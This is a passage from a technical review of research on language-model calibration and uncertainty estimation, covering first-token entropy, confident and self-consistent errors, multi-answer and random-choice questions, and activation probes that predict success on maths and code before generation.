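A base model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. Its loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 nats if the model gave that token 90%, and 2.30 nats if it gave it 10%. Unjustified confidence therefore raises the average loss, and training pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If most of the text is true, a confident answer should usually be true.

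### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a theory about whole answers. They group sampled responses by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and take the probability of the largest group as the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right.

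Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it has 70% confidence. On those questions, it could lower the probability of every response in the largest class so that they total 60%, and scale up the rest from 30% to 40%. When the largest class is right, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154 nats. When it is wrong, the loss falls by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288 nats. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023 nats

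so the model would do better with less confidence. If it had been right 70% of the time, the same change would have raised the loss by about 0.022 nats.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They consider every rule that raises or lowers the probability of the largest class by an amount that depends only on the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such rule would reduce its average loss.

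The next step is to assume that training has already found any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Proofs of weaker statements support this assumption. If it holds, a base model should be calibrated whenever these adjustments are easy to learn.

### What the model must predict before it starts

The adjustments apply to complete answers, but a model can only change the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose it begins with "Paris" 50% of the time, "The" 30% and "Lyon" 20%, and two thirds of the responses that begin with "The" name Paris. The model then answers Paris 70% of the time. To reduce that to 60% without otherwise changing the distribution, it must lower "Paris" to 43% and raise "The" to 30.5% and "Lyon" to 27%. It must also lower the chance of Paris after "The" from 67% to 56%.

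The model can make these changes only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely each opening is to lead to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit can make the adjustment if the model has these estimates at every step. In practice they test a simpler condition, whether the model can learn to predict its own distribution over answer classes from the question alone, without needing to know which class is right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* gives some independent support for this condition, because its probes could predict much of the variation in meaning from the last prompt token.

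To test the condition directly, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) to predict the models' own answers to maths word problems, given as one word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the original model was well calibrated. The poor predictions were for the reasoning responses and the smallest model's full sentences.

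### Base models and tuned models

The main tests covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 combinations of model, response style and question set. Two of the four question sets were mathematical, and the other two were TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA consists of factual questions chosen to be hard for older GPT models. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, using up to 10,000 questions from each set.

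Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or one sentence. Calibration error did not depend on accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated on hard questions as long as its confidence is low too.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The theory doesn't cover most of them, because it applies only to training with the loss described above. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing preferred responses, so a model can earn more reward by always giving its best guess, even if that guess is right only 60% of the time.

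Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps to isolate the cause. They tested the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and a third trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result, because fine-tuning on example conversations uses the ordinary loss. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and DPO is only one of several methods that the paper groups under reinforcement learning.

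### What this means for first-token scores

The theory concerns the probabilities of answers, which match first-token probabilities only if each answer has its own opening token. In that case there is a simple link to entropy. If the first-token entropy is H nats, the most likely token must have a probability of at least

e^(−H)

An entropy of 0.1 guarantees that one token has a probability of at least 90%, and corresponds to a phi_first of 0.978. In a calibrated base model, answers with an entropy that low should be right about 90% of the time or more, if the calibration also holds for this group of questions.

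High first-token confidence isn't a safe sign of a right answer for the tuned models that Gabriel and Wang tested. A phi_first of 0.978 means that one token has at least 90% of the probability, but the answer may be right much less often. They recommend setting thresholds separately for each domain and reporting error rates and coverage at several thresholds.

Tuning can leave AUROC unchanged even when it makes a model overconfident, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose tuning sharpens each distribution by cubing the probabilities and rescaling them. Splits of 60/40, 70/30 and 90/10 become about 77/23, 93/7 and 99.9/0.1. All three are now overconfident, but their order is the same.

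With more than two options, sharpening can change how questions rank by entropy. Suppose a model gives 45% to one token and 1% to each of 55 others on one question, and splits its probability evenly between two tokens on another. The even split has the lower entropy at first. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 puts more than 99.9% of the first distribution on one token and leaves the even split unchanged, so the first distribution then has the lower entropy. The AUROCs for phi_first show that much of the ranking remains in tuned models, but not whether tuning made it better or worse. Yeom and colleagues found that Llama base models ranked their answers about as well as the tuned versions did.

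### Errors made with high certainty

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, since one in twenty answers given with 95% confidence should be wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined a more puzzling kind, where a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can answer the question correctly. *HACK* used more prompts.

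Both studies collected six answers to each question, one greedy and five sampled at temperature 0.5, and counted the question as known if all six matched the reference answer. In *HACK*, about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and 31 to 35% of those in Natural Questions met this standard for the three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B).

The researchers then changed the prompt. Some versions asked for truthful answers, some imitated a hesitant user, and others resembled ordinary requests for help. The model now gave wrong answers to 4 to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7 to 14% of the known ones from Natural Questions. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

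Simhi and colleagues checked that the model had the knowledge by adjusting its activations in a direction associated with right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed every time. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

*HACK* measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. An answer counted as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. Of the errors on known questions, 9 to 43% were certain, compared with 10 to 40% in the first study. The table gives some of *HACK*'s percentages.

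| Model | Question set | Certain by first-token probability | Certain by semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B, base | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | TriviaQA | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | Natural Questions | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | TriviaQA | 27.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Natural Questions | 30.1% | 19.7% |
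| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | TriviaQA | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | Natural Questions | 28.7% | 24.0% |

In the Mistral rows, errors also had higher first-token probabilities after tuning. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base model and at least 0.9 in the tuned model. But when a threshold was fitted to each model, the share of high-certainty errors rose with tuning on TriviaQA and fell on Natural Questions. Tuning therefore seems to have changed the scale of first-token probabilities more than their ranking. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the tuned model had more high-certainty errors on both datasets.

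These percentages are shares of a small group, the errors on questions the model knew. The base Mistral model failed all six attempts on 32% of TriviaQA questions and knew 65%, but it answered about 5% of the known ones incorrectly under realistic prompts. Errors on known questions were therefore about 9% of all its errors, and those it made with certainty were less than 2%, as they were on Natural Questions. The total rate of confident errors may be higher, because both studies excluded errors on questions the model didn't know.

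### How surprising these errors are

A share of 9 to 43% may only reflect how much the certainty scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half its answers are right, and its AUROC is 0.83. The threshold that best separates equal numbers of right and wrong answers is 0.5. A quarter of the errors lie above it, and the same procedure would count them as certain errors even though the model's confidence is well calibrated. Only 4% of its errors have a confidence above 0.8.

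An answer can be classed as "certain" even when its first-token probability is below one half. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives one example from each of six models, with first-token probabilities of 0.89 to 0.99 for the tuned models but only 0.31 to 0.49 for the base models. A calibrated model would be wrong more often than right at those lower values.

Two of the six examples are also defensible answers. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, tuned Gemma named Molly Parker, who had the role in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. Base Gemma gave the standard term, "species richness", for the number of species in an area, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". *HACK* checked forty supposed errors by hand and found only one that was essentially right. But right answers tend to have high certainty, so those mistakenly marked wrong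 could make up a larger share of the certain errors than of errors overall.

Simhi and colleagues argue that errors made with high certainty are not just noise, because they recur when the prompt changes. They measured the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of errors made with high certainty under both by the number made with high certainty under either. On Natural Questions, with first-token probability as the measure of certainty, the overlap was 26 to 41%, compared with 5 to 14% for random groups of errors of the same size.

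Part of the overlap probably arises because a model's certainty about a question tends to stay similar across prompts. The earlier study by Simhi and colleagues also tested groups of the least certain errors, matched in size, which overlapped by 10 to 29%. The groups of confident errors overlapped more for every model and question set, at 18 to 36%. Some confident errors therefore persist across prompts, but the comparison with random groups exaggerates how unusual they are.

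### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats, whether or not it knows the right one. They drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the greedy answer. They then tested how well several scores separated right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples.

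The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen2.5 models and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, with questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, which covers science. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Score | Errors that varied | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
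| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy could hardly detect these errors, because it measures agreement between samples and Tan and colleagues selected the errors for having samples that agreed. The result for token probabilities is more informative because they played no direct part in the selection. At 0.56, they were only slightly better than guessing. The study did not test first-token entropy, which might do better because the average token probability also includes tokens that depend only on wording.

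Probes did much better, so activations may have their largest advantage over output probabilities on confident errors. But these probes used the last token of the finished response, and the researchers trained them separately for each kind of error. A probe that uses only the question, or is trained on an ordinary mix of errors, might not do as well.

Some self-consistent errors occur without extreme confidence, because a low sampling temperature, as in Gabriel and Wang's experiments, makes less likely answers even rarer. If a model's probability is split 80/20 between two answers, all 15 samples would give the more likely answer about 40% of the time at temperature 0.5, but less than 4% of the time at temperature 1.

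Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, which could make both entropy and sampling less useful for those models. Chauhan's results for GPT-4o and Gemini on TriviaQA fit this pattern.

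### Learned misconceptions

A model could repeat an error because it is well calibrated to its training texts. Suppose nine out of ten texts on a subject repeat the same false belief. A model that minimises its loss on those texts will give the false answer with a probability of about 90%. That probability matches what people write, but the resulting low entropy wrongly suggests that the answer is correct.

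Nakkiran and colleagues name the question set TruthfulQA as a case where they would expect different results. Their theory requires test questions that resemble the training text, but TruthfulQA's creators deliberately chose questions about common misconceptions.

Misconceptions may not explain most repeated errors, though. Models trained on similar text should share misconceptions, but Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is much larger and probably answers more of the questions correctly, so the overlap could be higher between models of equal size.

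The low overlap is the reason for adding a second model, which processes the first model's answer while a probe examines the second model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879. Even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the second model having learned more. If both models have learned the same misconception, neither probe is likely to detect it. Gabriel and Wang therefore don't expect phi_first to catch confident falsehoods reliably, and they recommend retrieval, external verification or human review where such errors would be dangerous.

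### Several right answers

High entropy can also be misleading. If someone asks for a member of the Commonwealth and the model is equally likely to name any of ten real members, each with a different first token, the entropy is 2.30 nats and phi_first is 0.5. A model guessing a birthplace among ten towns has the same values, but here every answer the model might give is right.

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) tested the effect in *MAQA* with 2,042 questions that each have several right answers. The models had to list the answers, and the researchers measured entropy at the first token of each answer. As an alternative, they sampled five complete responses and measured how much the responses agreed. The table compares AUROCs on multi-answer and single-answer questions for the three models they tested with both methods on general knowledge.

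| Model | Entropy, one right answer | Entropy, several | Agreement, one right answer | Agreement, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.718 | 0.644 | 0.816 | 0.621 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.810 | 0.701 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

On average, entropy lost 0.06 and agreement 0.04, but the models differed widely. Entropy lost almost nothing on Mistral, while agreement lost a great deal on Qwen. Yang and colleagues conclude that agreement is less affected, which is true for two of these three models. All three are old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

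Entropy still predicted correctness somewhat because the models did not spread their probability evenly over all the right answers. As the number of right answers grew, the probability of the most likely token fell, but the total probability of the five most likely tokens stayed about the same. Asking the models to list the most common answers first also improved the AUROCs.

Ambiguous questions caused less trouble. On AmbigQA, whose questions can have more than one reading, Llama-3-8B's AUROC for entropy was 0.786 for questions with one answer and 0.762 for those with several. Yang and colleagues found that the model usually settled on one reading and answered that, which it can't do when a question openly asks for several answers.

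### Requests for a random choice

If a user asks for a coin flip, heads and tails are both valid answers, and the first-token entropy should ideally be as high as two outcomes allow. *Certain but not Probable?* tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on ten requests of this kind, five times each, and then repeated them with wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". All the responses were valid, although DeepSeek sometimes left out part of the result, such as the colour of a roulette pocket. But the models' probabilities never matched the true odds. The table gives the entropies for GPT-4.1 in bits.

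| Request | Entropy of a fair choice | Plain request | Request for a fair or random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| Roll a die | 2.58 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Pick a playing card | 5.70 | 2.44 | 3.49 |
| Throw a dart at a map and name the country | 7.96 | 3.47 | 3.00 |

Both models answered "heads" on every coin flip and four on every die roll. A first-token score would rate the coin flip as almost perfectly reliable, even though a user who needed a fair coin would not get one. The dart's entropy of 3.47 bits is about 2.4 nats, higher than that of the birthplace guess, so the same score would flag an acceptable answer. Some values are not fully comparable with the true odds, because an answer such as a playing card takes several tokens and the APIs' 20-token limit lowers the computed entropy.

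### What more sampling can repair

More samples at temperature 1 give a better estimate of the model's distribution over answers, but they can't correct the distribution itself.

| Problem | Do more samples help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with several possible openings | Yes, after grouping by meaning | A prompt for very short answers |
| Different answers with the same first token | Yes | Entropy at the second token |
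| Confident error under one wording of the prompt | Rarely | Rewording the prompt |
| Learned misconception | No | An outside source |
| Several right answers | Not if each sample gives only one | Asking for the full list each time |
| Random choice | No, though samples can reveal biased odds | A random number generator |

Asking for full lists works because a model that has learned all the right answers should produce much the same list each time. If it gives only one answer per sample, ten samples may differ even though all ten are right.

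Rewording the prompt helps because the distribution depends on both the prompt and what the model has learned. In *HACK*, errors on known questions under two types of prompt overlapped by 29 to 47%, by the same measure as before. If both prompts cause equally many errors, between about a third and just over half of the errors under one would disappear under the other. The gain is probably smaller for confident errors, since they recur across prompts more often than randomly selected errors do. Comparing answers to several wordings of a question could still catch some errors that any number of samples from a single prompt would miss.

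## Answers reached by reasoning

A step-by-step solution may run to thousands of tokens before it states a result. Its first token is usually an opening such as "First", "Let" or "To", so its entropy measures uncertainty about how to start the explanation.

If a model opens its solutions with "Let" 60% of the time, "First" 30% and "To" 10%, the first-token entropy is 0.90 nats and phi_first is 0.81. A problem that the model always solves and one that it never solves could both produce these values.

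As with Gemma 4, the choice of opening made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. The researchers made the model start its solutions to GSM8K word problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens in turn. The most likely token had an average probability of 0.653 and led to a right answer 87.7% of the time. The twentieth was 50,000 times less likely, at about 0.00001, and led to a right answer 85.4% of the time.

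Reinforcement learning can make the first token even more predictable. The usual methods reward every token of a successful solution equally, including the opening. The most common opening appears in most of the rewarded solutions, so its probability rises even if it didn't contribute to their success. In the researchers' own training run, the top token's probability rose steadily.

This experiment compares different openings of answers to the same question, so it doesn't rule out a link between entropy and errors across questions. A model might open hard problems less predictably than easy ones, even if the choice of opening doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which first-token entropy predicted the difficulty of a reasoning step, but that finding covers individual steps rather than whole solutions.

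*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) came closer to a direct test, using two small models in reasoning mode. A baseline predicted success on MATH, a set of competition problems, from features of the question alone, such as its difficulty level, topic and length. Adding 15 measures from the first 512 tokens of reasoning, including entropy, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 17 problems in the test set, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a useful signal could still exist. Neither study gives an AUROC for the entropy of the first token alone.

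### The first token of the final answer

A system could instead wait until the reasoning is over and read the first token of the stated answer. By then, however, the reasoning has removed most of the uncertainty:

H(answer) = H(answer | reasoning) + I(answer; reasoning)

The left side is the uncertainty before the model starts. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty left after the model has written its reasoning, and the last term is the amount the reasoning removed.

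Suppose six out of ten attempts at a problem end in 42 and the other four in 36. Before the reasoning, the entropy over answers is 0.67 nats. By the end of each attempt, the model has already written something like "so the total is 36", and almost no uncertainty remains when it repeats the number. phi_first would therefore be close to 1 for all ten attempts, although at least four are wrong. Semantic agreement would still be about 0.6, because it compares separate attempts.

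The final answer may keep more of the signal than this example suggests. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) trained classifiers on how uncertainty changes over a response. Classifiers that used only the answer part had slightly lower AUROCs than those that used only the reasoning, but the answer part can include explanation as well as the result.

### A direction learned from trivia

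The prompt's activations are available before any reasoning starts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the correctness direction they had learned from TriviaQA and applied it to GSM8K. Its AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models and averaged 0.56. Training on more trivia questions did not help. Question embeddings and stated confidence scored 0.60 or lower.

They conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions in the activations. But the same direction had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps rather than in arithmetic generally. Directions trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations contain some information about success on these problems that can't be found by training on trivia questions.

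The result is also weaker evidence about written reasoning than it seems, because the six models in the transfer test probably gave most answers with little or no working. They solved only 11 to 44% of the GSM8K problems, while one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 88% in the experiments on first-token exploration, where it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers also did not prompt the one reasoning-trained model to reason.

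### Probes trained on mathematics

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, posted in February 2026, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained new probes on mathematics and code instead of transferring them from trivia. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the formatting tokens between the question and the response. For each model and question set, the researchers used separate validation questions to choose the layer and token position. They compared the probes with classifiers that used only the question's word frequencies or its length.

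The table gives AUROCs averaged over three sets of mathematical problems: MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 (a competition for strong school students). The majority vote is the model's most common answer across five attempts at each problem.

| Model | How it answered | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Majority of five | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
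| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Greedy | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority of five | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Greedy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority of five | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With greedy decoding, the probes scored between 0.68 and 0.84. They beat both baselines in five of the six rows, but question length alone did better in the other.

These averages give AIME's 30 questions the same weight as the 5,000 in MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only two AIME problems with greedy decoding, so its AUROC of 0.911 there depends on where the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the model's average AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.80.

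### More reasoning, weaker prediction

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. The researchers report that the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the high-effort AUROC to 0.76. They conclude that the signal is still present at high effort but is harder for a linear probe to extract.

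The results for each question set, all for the majority vote, make this conclusion doubtful:

| Question set | Test questions | Accuracy, low to high effort | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Neural network, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
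| Average of the three | | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

The accuracy figures of 86.6% and 92.0% are for MATH alone, where the AUROC did not fall. Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME. At high effort, the model got 28 of the 30 AIME problems right, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 depends on how it ranked the two wrong answers. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

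The neural network's recovery depends on the same two answers. On MATH and GSM8K, it did worse than the linear probe at high effort. On AMC, another school competition, the two methods' AUROCs match to three digits at every effort level. This is unlikely for separately trained classifiers and may be a copying error.

The best evidence for a decline comes from AMC, where the linear probe fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on nearly 3,000 questions. The word-frequency classifier also fell, from 0.692 to 0.625. That classifier doesn't use activations, so some of the decline must come from a change in which problems the model fails rather than in how the activations represent them.

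### What humans find hard and what models find hard

The AMC problems come with a difficulty score based on students' results in the competition. The researchers trained probes to predict this score and, separately, how often the model solved each problem. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Target | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
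|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model's success rate | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The activations predict what students find hard better than they predict the model's own results. Part of the gap comes from noise in the labels. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from five attempts per problem, which allows only six possible values, and at high reasoning effort the model probably solved most problems on all five attempts.

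Even so, the probes for the model's success predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the students' scores did at every effort level. The correlation between human difficulty and the probes' predictions fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as effort increased.

GPT-OSS wrote longer solutions to problems that students found hard, including many that it solved reliably. A long solution is therefore a poor sign that a problem is too hard for this model, although longer solutions were still wrong more often on average.

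### Sending each problem to the cheapest suitable model

A probe that predicts success before generation can help decide which model should answer. The researchers trained one for each of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, and GPT-OSS at its three effort levels. Their router chose the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

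where they scaled the cost to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a cheap model has an 80% chance of success and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a 95% chance and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the problem goes to the expensive model. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, and it goes to the cheap one.

On MATH, the router got 92.1% of problems right for $12.56, including the cost of running the probes. GPT-OSS at medium effort got 91.4% right for $11.78, and at high effort it got 92% right for $40.00. The router therefore matched the accuracy of high effort for about 70% less money, but using medium effort for every problem would also have saved about 70%. With λ = 0, the router reached 93%, one point above the best single option, and still cost less than high effort.

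The savings also depended on the question set. On AIME 2025, the router matched high effort's 93.3% accuracy at 37% lower cost, but the set has only 30 problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as any other option and nearly the cheapest, so using it for every question would have done as well as the router.

### Programs that the model has not written yet

Code is a convenient test because a program either passes its unit tests or fails them. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (June 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 40% of the tasks at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token predicted which tasks it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.881.

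Di Cicco repeated the experiment with 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets, using only the training tasks to choose the layer. To control for prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a regression that predicted each of the 2,560 activation values from the number of prompt tokens, then subtracted the prediction. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.842. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models based on length did no better.

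Length is a weak proxy for the information in a task's text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also used LiveCodeBench, and its word-frequency classifier did far better than length. The AUROCs below are for predicting whether at least one of five programs passed.

| Model | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
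| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

For the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained to reason, word frequencies were a better predictor than the probe. With GPT-OSS, the probe's AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.71. Di Cicco did not test a classifier on the words of the task, so much of the 0.881 could come from recognising difficult kinds of problem. The experiment also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for reasoning and may have made failure predictable on every task that needs a long program.

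### Why reasoning breaks calibration

In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, calibration requires a model to predict its own distribution over answers in advance. Reasoning is useful precisely when the model can't do this, because it needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. They therefore predicted that reasoning would disrupt a base model's calibration.

Consistent with this, base models in their experiments became underconfident on mathematical problems when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but often made up only a modest share of them. If 20 samples give 42 and the other 30 give scattered wrong answers, the model's confidence in 42 is 40%, which is far too low if it is right on nearly all such questions.

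Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems, so a single correction would not work for all reasoning.

### How much is settled before the reasoning starts

If a model forms its answer while reasoning, measurements taken on the prompt alone could not fully predict that answer. To test when the answer appears, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning to predict which of two answers the model would eventually give, whether right or wrong. The table averages their results over five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

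| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | AUROC for the eventual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.748 |

The probes could predict the answer nearly perfectly where reasoning added almost nothing. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often changed the answer, so the models seem to use this information. But the probes' performance is only loosely related to how much reasoning helps. Reasoning helped about equally on the sports and logic tasks, though their AUROCs differ by 0.16. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the highest AUROC (0.878).

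*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied correctness directly, using two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode on hard mathematics. The researchers cut off wrong solutions at many points, including before the first step, and had the model continue 8 or 16 times from each point. In more than half of the wrong solutions, no tested point led to a right answer more than 10% of the time. Those failures depended mainly on the problem, so a good probe could in principle predict them.

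In the remaining errors, the model could still have reached the correct answer when it began. Some solutions passed a point, typically 70 to 75% of the way through, after which they almost never recovered. Others could still have succeeded at the last point tested. The study may overstate the share of hopeless problems because it limited each continuation to 4,096 tokens, while the original solutions could run to about 16,000.

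Chance of this kind limits how well any score based on the prompt can predict correctness. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, for an accuracy of 60%. A score that gave each problem's exact chance of success would have an AUROC of 0.86. If more reasoning raised the two rates to 98% and 70%, accuracy would rise to 84%, but such a score would have an AUROC of only 0.76. These invented accuracies are close to GPT-OSS's on AMC, where the probe's AUROC also fell by 0.10. The probe's decline could therefore have occurred because more of the remaining errors were due to chance, even if the activations had not become harder to read.

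### Difficulty and the individual attempt

Bulut argues that most success in predicting reasoning outcomes comes from recognising difficult problems. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are attempts at the same problem, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

A score based only on the question gives every attempt at a problem the same value, so its AUROC within a problem is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a high AUROC can't show whether a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

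A model's success on other attempts at a problem is alone a strong predictor of whether a given solution is correct. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem, usually only one attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported for published probes.

Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 256 attempts at each problem. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, its AUROC was 0.496, about the same as guessing. By the sixteenth token, the result across problems was also indistinguishable from guessing. Bulut attributes this drop to information about the question fading from the latest token's activations as the model writes.

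In a later check, a probe trained to ignore differences between problems detected a small signal within problems, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of this signal came from three problems with few failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports more positive results. Early activations could separate two answers to the same question, although they added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

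Deciding whether to trust a particular solution requires information about that attempt, but routing does not, because the router chooses a model before any attempt exists.

### Signals that appear during the reasoning

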